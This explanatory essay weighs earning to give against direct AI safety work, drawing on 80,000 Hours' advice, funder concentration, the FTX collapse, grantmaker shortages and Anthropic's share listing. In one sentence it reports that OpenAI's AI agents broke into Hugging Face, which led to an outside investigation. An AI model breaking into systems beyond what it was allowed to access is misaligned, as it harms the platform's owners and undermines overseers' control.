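# Earning to give or working directly on AI safety: how shifts in funding change the choice

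## The two paths and who pays for AI safety

AI safety is research, policy work and advocacy aimed at preventing advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe, either because people misuse it or because they lose control of it. AI companies and governments pay for part of this work, but the field's nonprofits and independent researchers rely heavily on donations. A person who worries about AI can therefore help by working in the field or by donating to it.

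An accountant earns $70,000 a year, has no background in machine learning or policy, and thinks AI risk matters more than other causes. She could keep her job and *earn to give*, which means taking or keeping a paid job chiefly to donate a substantial part of the income. Or she could look for *direct work*, a job whose own output is meant to reduce AI risk. Her lack of technical training doesn't rule this out, because direct work includes not only research but also keeping a research group's books, handling its press, lobbying legislators and deciding on grants.

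The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, which became known largely for the idea, uses a stricter definition in *Earning to give*. The job has to pay more than the person would otherwise have earned, and the work itself has to be harmless or better. The donor gives a large fraction of the extra earnings, typically 20–50% of total salary, to highly effective organisations that are short of money. For the accountant, that means $14,000 to $35,000 a year. Under this definition, someone who gives 10% and changes nothing else about her career is a donor but isn't earning to give. It is arguable whether a person who stays in the same job is earning "more than otherwise", though 80,000 Hours does recommend the path to people who already earn well and don't want to switch.

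The organisation's usual example involves a much larger donation than the accountant's. In it, Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer at Google, earns $250,000 and donates half. That leaves him $125,000 to live on and pays for nearly two nonprofit chief executives at $65,000 each. The accountant's $14,000 would cover about a fifth of one such salary, and the salary figures date from 2012. Kaufman left Google in 2022 for direct work on a project that monitors wastewater for new pandemics, and he now expects most of his impact to come from his job.

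### What 80,000 Hours has advised

Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill founded 80,000 Hours in July 2011, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *80,000 Hours*. The forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. 80,000 Hours strongly emphasised earning to give in its early years, then shifted towards direct work from about 2015.

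Part of that shift was a correction of its public image. At a conference in August 2014, the staff found that many attendees, supposedly the people who knew the group best, saw it mainly as promoting earning to give. 80,000 Hours lists this in *Our mistakes* and adds that it had always thought only a minority should take that path. In July 2015, though, MacAskill conceded that the group used to believe a large proportion of people should earn to give, and that it had led with the idea "very heavily as a marketing strategy" (80,000 Hours, 2015).

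MacAskill asked four staff members, himself included, what share of altruistic graduates from a good university, open to any career, should aim to earn to give for the long term. They answered 10%, 15%, 15% and 20%. MacAskill called this a straw poll, and it is less useful to the accountant than it seems, because the question was about young people with good credentials who could enter any career.

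MacAskill's reasons bear on her more directly. Effective altruist organisations were reporting that they lacked people more than money. Such a field is *talent-constrained*, meaning that money goes unspent because there aren't enough people to run, staff or evaluate projects. (In a *funding-constrained* field, good projects go undone for lack of money.) Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, was planning to spend most of its billions over the following 30 to 40 years, and would need people to spend the money well. AI research, a tiny niche a couple of years before, had already attracted millions from Elon Musk and others. MacAskill also thought that, because many people will only consider jobs they would enjoy anyway, those willing to take any job should choose one that fewer others would take.

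He hedged all this by writing that the shortage of people might be temporary, and he named AI research as a field that could start new activities and absorb far more money. He also thought that far too few altruistic people outside the movement considered earning to give at all. Others in the movement thought he had the proportion badly wrong. In an August 2015 reply, *Peter Hurford thinks that a large proportion of people*, Hurford suggested closer to 50%, and perhaps as high as 80%, partly because each employee of these organisations creates so much room for donations.

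By 2018, 80,000 Hours' *These are the world's highest impact career paths according to our research* listed only one form of earning to give, quantitative trading, which doesn't help an accountant on a middling salary. The forum post *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours research that might help with job* describes some readers who wrongly concluded that the organisation considered earning to give a bad option for almost everyone. 80,000 Hours still thought it was the best option for people with a comparative advantage in it, meaning those who give up the least direct work for each dollar they earn and donate.

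80,000 Hours published its main article on earning to give in September 2014 and last updated it in March 2023, according to its archive. The version online in September 2026 still described Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, only as "charged with fraud", years after a court had sentenced him to prison. The article concludes that earning to give isn't "typically the best way to make an impact" but is worth considering for many people. It suits someone who is good at a higher-earning job and has no equally good alternative, who hasn't found direct work that fits, or who wants to support a cause where money is the scarcer input. The article lists accounting among the regular jobs in which the corrupting effects of great wealth are not a big worry.

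The 2026 edition of 80,000 Hours' career guide, *How to make a difference*, lists earning to give first among five approaches, but presents it "mostly as a baseline", a way of doing good that is open to many people and that most readers could improve on. In September 2025, AI policy and technical AI safety research topped 80,000 Hours' online ranking of top careers. Operations work, the accountant's most likely route into AI safety, was also ranked, while earning to give was among the unranked extras. By June 2026, the site's menu grouped eight AI-focused paths under one heading and put both earning to give and operations management under "Other top paths". A menu is weak evidence of what 80,000 Hours thinks, but neither of the accountant's realistic options was in the group it put first.

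### How money reaches a project

Two steps usually separate a large donor from a researcher's salary. First, an adviser or a fund helps the donor decide what to support. Then a grantmaker, often at the same adviser or fund, finds candidates, checks their plans and budgets, and recommends an amount. After that, the organisation gets the money and hires.

The biggest such chain starts with Moskovitz and Tuna. They have given away more than $5 billion through Good Ventures, which has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. The staff work at Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until late 2025), a funder and adviser that the couple co-founded. It usually finds its AI grants through its own research, and less often through applications. One of these grants, for $36 million, went to the nonprofit Redwood Research. After OpenAI's AI agents broke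 into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside investigators, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Someone at Coefficient Giving had to judge Redwood worth $36 million before the donors' money could pay for that kind of expertise.

Three smaller funders matter for what follows, and the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of the field's donors that was current in August 2026, describes each of them:

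- **The Survival and Flourishing Fund** dates from 2019 and distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, who made his fortune at Skype. It takes applications in rounds, and most of its grants go to reducing the risk that AI poses to human survival.
- **The Long-Term Future Fund** began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism. It makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals, independent researchers and new projects, and accepts donations from the public. In August 2026 it was in a transitional period, with possible delays in paying grants.
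- **Longview Philanthropy**, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, mainly advises very rich donors. It designs their giving strategies and recommends grants, and also runs some funds of its own.

The accountant can give directly to an organisation she chooses herself, or give to a pooled fund and let its staff choose, as a grantmaker would. Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund, which covers catastrophic risks from AI and other new technologies, is open to anyone. Longview reports that 2,171 donors gave it $1.5 million in 2025, an average of about $690 each. A gift of $14,000 would be about twenty times that average, but very small compared with the more than $60 million that Longview directed that year, most of it from major philanthropists.

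Few people work at the funders that pass money from donors to AI safety projects. The bulletin counts about 110 full-time workers on AI safety at eleven funders, 70 of them at Coefficient Giving and one at the Long-Term Future Fund. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a post by a member of Coefficient Giving's AI staff, argues that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into the field within several years, but that most of this money is held up because very few people can vet projects or recruit founders for new ones. The post is a job advertisement, so it may overstate the shortage, but the headcount makes its claim plausible. With so few grantmakers, a project can remain short of cash for quite a while after donors pledge large sums.

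### How concentrated the funding is

Todd (2024), in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, estimated that more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety came from Good Ventures, through what was then Open Philanthropy. He excluded government and industry money. He was well placed to judge, having just helped choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but "more than half" is only a lower bound, and the actual share could be much higher.

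Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture and a critic of the field, also sees its money as concentrated. She has spent years mapping what she regards as an "AI doom" ecosystem of think tanks and nonprofits. Fortune (2025) reported her view that much of the money behind hundreds of these groups can be traced to a small circle of donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried. By her count, they had together put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI. This total can't be compared with Todd's percentage because it combines several donors, including Bankman-Fried, who was already bankrupt and convicted.

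Todd's estimate covers only Good Ventures' money. Coefficient Giving, which directs that money, now also directs money from other donors, so its share of the field's funding is larger. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in his annual letter that it had directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures.

The 2025 entries in the bulletin's table add up to roughly $550 million, of which Coefficient Giving accounts for about 72%. If a fifth of Coefficient Giving's share came from other donors, as it did across its causes as a whole, then Good Ventures supplied a little under 60% of the field's philanthropy, which fits Todd's estimate. The compiler calls many of the figures best guesses and warns that some money is counted twice, as when one funder gives to another. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling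 Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives a 2025 total of $351 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, against the bulletin's $400 million. With the lower figure, Coefficient Giving's share is about 70%.

The same table implies a share of about 56% for 2026. Coefficient Giving expects to give far more than before, but so does Longview, and the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing to AI safety in 2025, is listed at $250 million. Much of this is forecast. If the forecasts hold, the field will still have one dominant funder, but it will also have a few other large ones for the first time.

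Coefficient Giving has described its and Good Ventures' share of the funding as concentrated, and has invited other donors to correct its blind spots. It is also the biggest funder of the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, which discloses this in a footnote to its earning-to-give page. Someone who wants to know whether the field needs her money should be aware of this, though it's no reason to think the advice is dishonest.

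### What the choice turns on

The accountant's choice depends on four quantities. For giving, they are the size of her gift and the value of the *marginal dollar*, the next dollar anyone gives. The marginal dollar can do much less than the average one if a large funder has already paid for the best projects, or much more if she finds a good project that the large funder won't fund. For working directly, they are her chance of getting a useful job and how much better she would do it than the person who would otherwise be hired.

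They fit together in a simple way if she can look for work while keeping her job, since a failed search then leaves her donating as before. Write *G* for her yearly gift, *m* for the good that a marginal dollar does, *D* for the extra good she would do over the next candidate, *p* for her chance of being hired and *C* for the cost of searching, with *D* and *C* also measured per year. Ignoring anything she would still donate from a nonprofit salary, the search is worthwhile when

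*p* × (*D* − *G* × *m*) > *C*

So the first step is to check whether *D* is greater than *G* × *m*. Suppose an organisation would value hiring her over its second choice as much as an extra $40,000 a year, and her alternative is to give that same organisation $14,000 a year. Taking the job would then be worth $26,000 a year more to the organisation than her donations, and even a one-in-ten chance of getting it would be worth $2,600 a year before subtracting the cost of the search. If the organisation would value hiring her over its second choice at only $10,000 a year, she should stay where she is, however good her chances of getting the job.

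80,000 Hours suggests finding this out by asking the organisation whether it would rather have, say, $30,000 a year from her or have her on the staff with no donation. It admits that she can't always ask so bluntly, and that people early in a career can't easily judge how good they would become. The comparison with the next candidate is the hardest part to pin down. 80,000 Hours used to emphasise this comparison, which it called replaceability, but later decided that it had presented the idea too simply and might have led some people to turn down jobs they should have taken.

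## How the supply of money has changed since 2022

The value of the accountant's marginal dollar, *m* in the comparison above, depends mostly on what other donors do. Suppose a funder knows of ten projects that cost $1 million each. The best would do 10 units of good per dollar, the next 9, and so on down to 1, and the funder pays for the best ones first. With $4 million, it can fund the projects worth 7 or more per dollar. Its *funding bar*, the lowest expected value per dollar at which it will still make a grant, is then 7, and its next dollar would do 6 units of good. If its budget doubles to $8 million, the next dollar would do only 2.

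Suppose the boom draws new people into the field, so that there are two projects at each level, and the budget then drops back to $4 million. The funder can afford only the two projects worth 10 and the two worth 9. An outside donor can then pay for a project worth 8, so her gift does four times as much good as at the height of the boom, and more than it did before the boom.

All this assumes that the funder can tell a project worth 9 from one worth 2. If its staff have time to assess only three projects a year, $1 million of the original $4 million goes unspent. Another $1 million from an outside donor would go unspent too, even though a project worth 7 lacks funding. In that case, extra money helps only if the donor finds the project herself.

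### The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with money from Bankman-Fried's exchange. It planned to give away at least $100 million that year and up to $1 billion, according to The Block's *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior*. AI safety was only one of its causes. Going by its public database, it made about $32 million of AI safety grants between February and August, including $5 million to Ought, a nonprofit building an AI research assistant, and $1.5 million for theoretical work at Cornell on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend). That was nearly half of what Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in the whole of 2022, which was a little over $70 million. However, some of the money for the listed grants may never have reached the recipients.

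The FTX Future Fund team resigned on 10 November 2022. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner, MacAskill and two colleagues wrote in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* that they could no longer process grants and had fundamental questions about the integrity of the business behind the fund. Reynolds (2022), in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, reported that they also expected many committed grants to go unpaid. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, which put grants paid in the previous three months at risk of being clawed back, so some organisations left theirs unspent.

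In April 2026, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum recalled that many people had quit earning-to-give jobs in 2022 to start AI safety organisations, only for the funds to disappear a few months later. The commenter tentatively guessed that hundreds of people had made costly career decisions they came to regret. This is one person's memory, not a count, but it matches the last stage of the ten-project example, in which the money returned to its old level, the field had more people in it, and the bar rose. The timing was bad for people who had been earning to give, because they stopped donating shortly before donations became scarce.

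### The shortage of 2023

By the following summer, applicants could clearly see the shortage. Wentworth (2023), in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, wrote that grantmakers had for years told him they lacked people and projects to fund, and that within a month or two this had reversed. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who was living on a grant himself, said he was passing on word of mouth. His examples included Lightspeed Grants, a new fund backed mainly by Tallinn, which received about 600 applications for a first round of $5 million. He had heard that far more of them met a basic standard of promise than the fund could pay for.

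Wentworth told people with a lot of money to give it now, but he was more careful about careers. He wrote that earning to give might look useful again, but that committing to it would be a bet that the shortage would last. Anyone who spent 2023 and 2024 retraining for a better-paid job would have started donating just as the largest funder's grants began to grow rapidly. The accountant didn't need to make that bet, because she already had a salary and could give during the shortage without planning her career around it.

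In September 2023 Linchuan Zhang, one of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers, estimated that the fund would be short about $450,000 a month for the next six months. This was partly because Open Philanthropy, which provided about 40% of the fund's money in 2022, was switching from direct grants to matching other people's donations, up to $3.5 million. A gift of $14,000 would have covered about one day of the shortfall, or roughly three-quarters of the fund's median AI safety grant in 2022, which was $19,000.

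Not everyone agreed that money was what the field lacked. One person replying to Wentworth had asked Open Philanthropy staff, who said they had too few qualified grantmakers to distribute money fast enough. Another pointed out that Open Philanthropy had publicly raised its funding bar after FTX collapsed because less money was available, as funders do when money is the limit. Its AI safety spending did fall, to about $46 million in 2023, though large multi-year grants make its yearly totals vary widely.

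*New roles on my team*, a recruitment post from that autumn, described Open Philanthropy's technical safety giving as far below where it should settle and said the team needed to hire to raise it. At the time, Ajeya Cotra was the only grantmaker there working mainly on technical safety. Both sides were probably right, but about different funders. Open Philanthropy, the largest, couldn't evaluate projects fast enough to spend its money, while the Long-Term Future Fund didn't have enough cash for all the projects it wanted to support.

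The reply most relevant to the accountant's question came from FAR, a nonprofit that does alignment research. FAR would still rather hire someone who met its standard than have that person earn to give for it, but it said the comparison was "getting a lot closer". People with excellent earning potential and a limited fit for AI safety might well do more by donating, but the accountant, whose fit is limited, doesn't have excellent earning potential.

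### More money than people to judge it

Two years later, the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, was growing fast. *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (Mendel, 2025) reported that its technical AI safety team made $40 million in grants in 2024 and would make over $140 million in 2025. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* gives a total for all of the funder's AI safety work, using a 2025 figure that Coefficient Giving supplied privately. The rows below cover different kinds of work, so comparisons are meaningful only within each row.

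| What the figure covers | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety grants (Mendel) | $40 million | over $140 million | no figure |
| Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (Coefficient Giving) | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion expected |
| All its AI safety giving (80,000 Hours) | no figure | over $400 million | over $1 billion planned |

In 2017, by comparison, all donors together gave AI safety about $9 million.

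The technical team also tripled its headcount in the year its grants more than tripled, and by its own estimate the spread of impact per dollar stayed about the same. This suggests that the team had been short of staff to evaluate projects, rather than short of money or good projects. If good projects had been running out, the extra money would have gone to weaker ones and quality would have dropped. If money had been the limit, new staff might have chosen better projects but couldn't have raised the total granted.

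Some of them didn't exist until somebody went looking for them. The researcher Jason Gross asked Mendel for $10,000 of computing for an experiment. After several conversations about more ambitious plans, Gross and a collaborator got $1 million and later founded Theorem, a company that works on mathematically verifying software.

The growth may instead have started with a decision to spend more, which produced both the hiring and the grants. Coefficient Giving raised its giving across all causes by over 50% in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, and has since cited forecasts that powerful AI will arrive sooner as a reason to go faster. The projects may also have improved. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by one of its grantmakers, rates the opportunities in technical safety as significantly better than in 2021. And the claim that quality held steady comes from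 the people who made the grants, in a post meant to recruit more grantmakers. A staff shortage is still the more likely explanation, because Coefficient Giving had already called its technical safety spending too slow in its review of 2024, and partly blamed the difficulty of hiring senior people.

Luke Muehlhauser, who leads some of Coefficient Giving's AI grantmaking, made the strongest version of the claim that grantmakers are the bottleneck in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. He wrote that with one fewer grantmaker, tens of millions of dollars usually "just sit in an account for another year". The blogger Scott Alexander replied that he could immediately name five organisations that could each use another $10 million, including the AI evaluator METR and the research training programme MATS. He added that the Survival and Flourishing Fund moves millions to groups like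 these after a month or two of work by temporary evaluators. If that works, it raises the question of why Coefficient Giving can't do the same.

Muehlhauser gave several reasons why a good group might still be short of money. It might be waiting in Coefficient Giving's queue, or its needs might have grown since its last grant and nobody has had time to check. More grantmakers would help with those staff shortages, but not with the other reasons he gave. The group might be looking for other funders so as not to depend on one, which is a real shortage of money from other donors. Or its next project might do some good but still fall below the bar for funding. Alexander's objection therefore seems about half right.

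Spending in 2026 makes it harder to believe that staff numbers strictly limit how much funders can give. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025, and its staff can't have grown twelvefold. It made larger grants and spent less time on each. Its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That grant nearly equals the whole 2024 figure in the table. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides its investigator. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman got $10 million towards an institute within 12 days of the first conversation.

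So a shortage of staff seems to limit the number of grants more than the amount of money granted. A funder can distribute a lot of money by giving more to people it already trusts, while small and unfamiliar projects wait. In spring 2026, Coefficient Giving closed one of its open calls for proposals because it needed the staff to recruit founders.

Founders are scarce as well. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* reports that funders get no promising applications for most of the activities they would like to support, such as policy work in neglected countries. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving began advertising for such people through *Project Tailwind* (2026), a call for anyone able to launch an ambitious AI safety initiative. Another $14,000 in the same pool would do little about either shortage, though a rising total can hide gaps in funding, such as the areas that Good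 Ventures has stopped supporting.

### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at $83 each. Its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, a commitment worth $112 billion at that price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, which would be worth about $75 billion at the company's debut valuation of $1.5 trillion.

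The founders pledged a fraction of their wealth, so the value of the pledges changes with Anthropic's valuation. In February 2026, at a private valuation of $380 billion, the pledges were worth about $38 billion. On 24 November, the stock fell below its offer price (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*), so within a week the pledges were worth less than $112 billion.

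Anthropic's share price fell roughly 15%, from about $97 at the first close to just under $83, which was less than some headlines implied. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company closed its first day at $1.76 trillion and later slipped towards $1 trillion, but the two figures appear to count different sets of shares. *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (Reuters, 2026) gives two values for the same day, $1.6 trillion with all the shares the company may still have to issue and $1.2 trillion without them.

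Much less than this is available to spend. Many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and they may not hurry to do so even then. When staff could sell some shares in April 2026, so many kept theirs that buyers couldn't get the amounts they wanted, according to *Most donors get risk wrong*.

The company matches employees' gifts of equity with shares of its own. For early hires, it could add three shares for every one they gave, turning a $1 million gift into $4 million, as Olson (2026) reported in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*. About half the staff take part in donation matching. But a matched gift may go into a donor-advised fund, an account where the money can stay for years before the donor recommends a charity.

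It is unclear how much of this money is meant for AI safety. Nonprofits working on global health and animal welfare hope for a share, and at least one co-founder plans to give to Trump Accounts, a US savings programme for children. Anthropic says much of its safety research will stay inside the company, and it mentions work on AI's effects on jobs as one possible use of the benefit fund.

Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe has estimated that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could together give $37–100 billion a year across all causes. If, for illustration, 5% of the lower figure went to AI safety, that would be $1.85 billion a year, well above the roughly $1 billion that Coefficient Giving plans for 2026.

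The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is far larger than its expected grants to AI safety. It owns about 26% of OpenAI, a stake that Olson valued at $130 billion. The *AI safety funder bulletin* projects that it will give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, less than 0.2% of the value of that stake. This figure is extrapolated from $130 million of announced grants, and the programme behind it also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people.

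Expected money can change the value of a donation before anyone grants it. Coefficient Giving is spending faster partly because it expects many new donors and wants organisations to be big enough to use their money when it comes. If those donors don't arrive, the field will have hired people it can't keep paying, as it did in 2022. Months before the listing, an Anthropic employee warned forum readers against making hard-to-reverse career decisions that depended on it. The listing has now happened, but donations to the field could still fall short of expectations because of the share price, the wait until spring or the donors' choice of causes.

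### If AI shares fall

In his talk *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025), Austin Chen, who runs the funding platform Manifund, estimated that the world spends between 100 and 1,000 times as much on AI as on AI safety. He argued that even if this ratio stayed constant, safety funding would grow along with AI spending, and billions of dollars in Anthropic and OpenAI shares would soon add to it. By the same reasoning, safety funding would fall if AI share prices halved. Stan calls independent scrutiny of AI companies a "derivative" of their valuations, meaning that the money for it rises and falls with their share prices.

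*AI stocks could crash*, a 2024 forum post, notes that Good Ventures still seemed to own shares in Meta and that other donors had stakes in Anthropic. A crash would probably also hit other shares and cryptocurrency, and donors' capital might halve. The post still predicts a milder funding squeeze than the one after FTX collapsed.

FTX's collapse eliminated a funder and grants it had already promised, but if Anthropic's valuation halved, its founders' pledges would still be worth about $56 billion. And if a shortage of people to evaluate grants is limiting spending, the first money lost would be money that evaluators had not yet had time to allocate.

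Some donors may even want this exposure. If AI companies do well because AI is advancing quickly, donors will have more money when the danger is greatest, and if shares crash because progress slows, there will be less danger to address. But shares can also fall because interest rates rise or a competitor catches up, neither of which makes AI safer. *Most Anthropic equity that will ever be used for longtermist* argues that anyone allocating this charitable wealth from scratch would put only a small fraction of it into Anthropic.

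An accountant's salary doesn't depend much on the price of AI shares. If they crashed, she would probably still have her $14,000 to give, when many larger donors would have less and each dollar would do more good.

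## What a small donor adds beside a very large one

The accountant's $14,000 is about 0.0014% of the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving plans to spend on AI safety in 2026. That percentage matters less than how the large funder responds to her gift. If the funder would have paid for the same project anyway, her gift mainly changes what Coefficient Giving does with its own money.

### What the large funder does with the money it saves

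Todd estimated in 2021 that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruist causes, and some people on ordinary incomes were starting to doubt that their donations mattered. Todd answered with the example of Open Philanthropy's recent $11 million grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley. If a small donor adds $1,000, the center may spend $1,000 more, which does about as much good as the last $1,000 of the large grant. Or Open Philanthropy may give the center $1,000 less next time and have $1,000 left for another grant. This second effect is *displacement*, which forum writers call "funging". Todd argued that in both cases the donor's money does about as much good as Open Philanthropy's marginal dollars, without the donor doing any research beyond reading its list of grants.

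A critic on the forum, writing a "red-team" reply (a deliberate attempt to break an argument), asked what Open Philanthropy would do with the $1,000 it saved. A funder that spends a fixed budget each year will pass the money on to its next-best project. But a funder that pays for everything above a fixed bar, or for everything its staff have time to assess, already has more money than it is using, so the $1,000 will stay in its account. Todd himself thought donors were spending only about 1% of the available money each year. The critic concluded that small donors should look for tiny or odd projects that a foundation wouldn't touch, and that most readers would do better to try ambitious direct work than to earn to give.

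Todd replied that someone who means to give away a fortune over several decades will respond to extra money by slightly lowering their bar for funding and spending more, though this may take years. In his made-up example, the first $1 billion spent on a problem does 1,000 units of good per dollar and the next $10 billion does 100. Donors with $10 billion would average 190 units per dollar. Another $1 million from small donors would do only 100 units per dollar, which is below that average but the same as the large donors' last $1 million.

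A formula makes the disagreement easier to see. Write *f* for the share of the gift that the large funder takes back by giving less, *V* for the good a dollar does at the project the donor chose, and *M* for the good it does in the funder's next grant. Freed money may also wait unspent, so *s* is a discount between 0 and 1 for the delay. Then

value per dollar = (1 − *f*) × *V* + *f* × *s* × *M*

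Todd assumed that *V* and *M* are about equal and that *s* is close to 1, in which case *f* makes no difference. His critic thought *s* was close to 0. The table uses invented figures, with *V* = 1 and *M* = 0.7.

| What the large funder does when she gives $1 | *f* | *s* | Value per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 80 cents less and soon grants it elsewhere | 0.8 | 1 | 0.76 |
| Gives 80 cents less, which loses half its value while waiting | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
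| Gives 80 cents less and never spends it | 0.8 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Nothing, because it avoids this kind of project | 0 | any | 1.00 |
| Adds a dollar of its own | −1 | 1 | 1.30 |

The last row can happen in practice. According to Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source, so a dollar from someone else can allow Good Ventures to give about a dollar more. The project gains $2 and the funder's next grant loses $1, which gives 2 − 0.7 = 1.3. If the funder's dollar would otherwise have sat waiting, with *s* at 0.5, the result rises to 1.65. The shortage of grantmakers therefore makes displacement worse but matching more valuable.

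That shortage means *s* is probably below 1 now. Still, 0.5 looks too pessimistic if the typical delay is about a year, unless a dollar for AI safety loses half its value in that time. The accountant will find *f* harder to judge, because funders have a reason to keep their plans vague. If she knew that a large funder would fill a gap, she would give elsewhere. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy*, which introduces a platform for sharing the cost of grants, describes the same problem among funders generally. Each would like to give last, since the others' gifts leave it more money for projects that only it cares about.

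Michael Townsend, then a researcher at Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to effective charities, took a different approach to the question in 2022. He was writing for longtermists, people who think the most important effects of their actions are those on the far future. A longtermist can always give to a malaria charity and save a life for about $5,000, so she should give to AI safety only if she expects that to do more good. By that benchmark, the accountant's $14,000 does at least as much good each year as saving two or three lives.

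Townsend compared donating money with spending it on oneself. He expected people well suited to direct work to do more good through that work, and said he wasn't claiming that anyone had undervalued earning to give. His benchmark may also now be slightly lower, because he relied on estimates from the charity evaluator GiveWell. After committing $1 billion to GiveWell, Coefficient Giving conceded that GiveWell's marginal dollar would do less good than in recent years, according to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*. It even called it "perfectly rational", to some degree, for other donors to move their money.

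### The gaps that Good Ventures leaves

A donor can avoid the problem of displacement by choosing projects that the large funder won't support. In December 2024, Todd listed several areas that Good Ventures had recently left:

- many Republican-leaning think tanks, such as the Foundation for American Innovation
- work on problems that would remain even if AI systems did what their makers intended, such as whether AI systems can be sentient
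- the rationality community, including the LessWrong forum and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)
- outreach to high school students

He guessed that groups in the neglected areas could reach only about 25% of the available philanthropic money. Based on the Survival and Flourishing Fund round he had just worked on, he estimated that they faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher than elsewhere. That round gave away more than $19 million, above its target of $5–15 million, and still left gaps.

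In the table, the large funder's next grant is worth 0.7 per dollar, so if the bar is 1.5 to 3 times as high, a project just below it is worth 1.05 to 2.1 per dollar. With *f* at 0, the donor's money adds all of that value. This is roughly 1.4 to 2.8 times the 0.76 she adds by giving to a project the funder would mostly have paid for anyway. But the estimate comes from one person's experience of one round, and she gets this return only if she can find the projects just below the bar.

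Not every gap on Todd's wider list lasted. He thought Good Ventures was underfunding technical safety nonprofits, partly because there were too few staff to assess them, but Coefficient Giving eased that shortage by hiring in 2025. Gaps that come from a donor's preferences seem likely to last longer. In October 2025, Coefficient Giving still cited conservative policy groups as an example of what might not suit Good Ventures.

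On the same page, it estimated that the opportunities it recommends to outside donors are typically 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety dollar. One reason for caution is that the page is an appeal for donors. The estimate also covers grants that professionals choose for people giving at least $250,000 a year, so the accountant can't assume that a group she picks herself will do as well. Finally, the estimate predates the 2026 expansion. Good Ventures' marginal dollar has probably become less valuable since then, which would raise the ratio, but other large donors have started filling the same gaps, which would lower it.

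The red-team author asked why a donor should trust a project that Open Philanthropy hasn't funded, or add money to one that it has. Forethought, a group that studies large strategic questions about advanced AI, is a middle case. Coefficient Giving and Longview have both evaluated and endorsed it and pitch it to their donors, but it still said during a hiring round that it might find more good people than it could afford to hire. A donor can support a group like this without second-guessing the experts, although the other donors being pitched may provide the money first.

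A member of Open Philanthropy's AI governance team made a broader case for small gifts in late 2024, in a personal capacity and over the objections of several senior colleagues. Large funders miss events and career changes that need money within days, for example. They also don't have the staff time for very small requests, because checking a $500 grant may take nearly as long as checking a $50,000 one. But the same grantmaker pointed out that people already working in AI safety are the most likely to hear about such opportunities. The accountant has no such network, though she might know one person who needs $3,000 to take a course, and she would judge that person better than any foundation could.

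Some organisations need her money because of where it comes from. The AI evaluator METR, for example, can't take money from the OpenAI Foundation and remain a credible judge of OpenAI's models. European policy groups likewise benefit from visibly European donors. As more of the field's money comes from people who own shares in AI companies, donations from a salary at an unrelated business become more useful. But METR's budget is so large that hundreds of accountants would have to donate to make a noticeable difference to its independence.

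### Political and advocacy giving

In April 2026, a forum writer argued that donors to AI safety should give less to research and more to political advocacy. The argument depends on the difference between two types of US nonprofit. Donors can deduct gifts to a 501(c)(3) from their taxable income, but the law limits its lobbying and bars it from election campaigns. A 501(c)(4) can lobby without limit, but gifts to it aren't deductible. Most private foundations, donor-advised funds and employer matching schemes therefore give little or nothing to 501(c)(4)s, which leaves individuals to make up the shortfall. The writer compared the $105 million that 11 large technology companies spent on federal lobbying in 2025 with the $310,000 spent by one safety group, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The comparison exaggerates the imbalance, because the companies lobby about much besides AI and the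 Action Fund isn't the only safety group that lobbies.

The post includes a tax calculation for a donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a 501(c)(3). Since 2026, donations up to 0.5% of income have not been deductible, so this donor can't deduct the first $25,000. Deducting the other $975,000 at a 35% rate saves $341,250 in tax, so the gift costs the donor $658,750. Giving $658,750 to a 501(c)(4) would cost the donor the same amount, and the writer thought this smaller gift would do more good.

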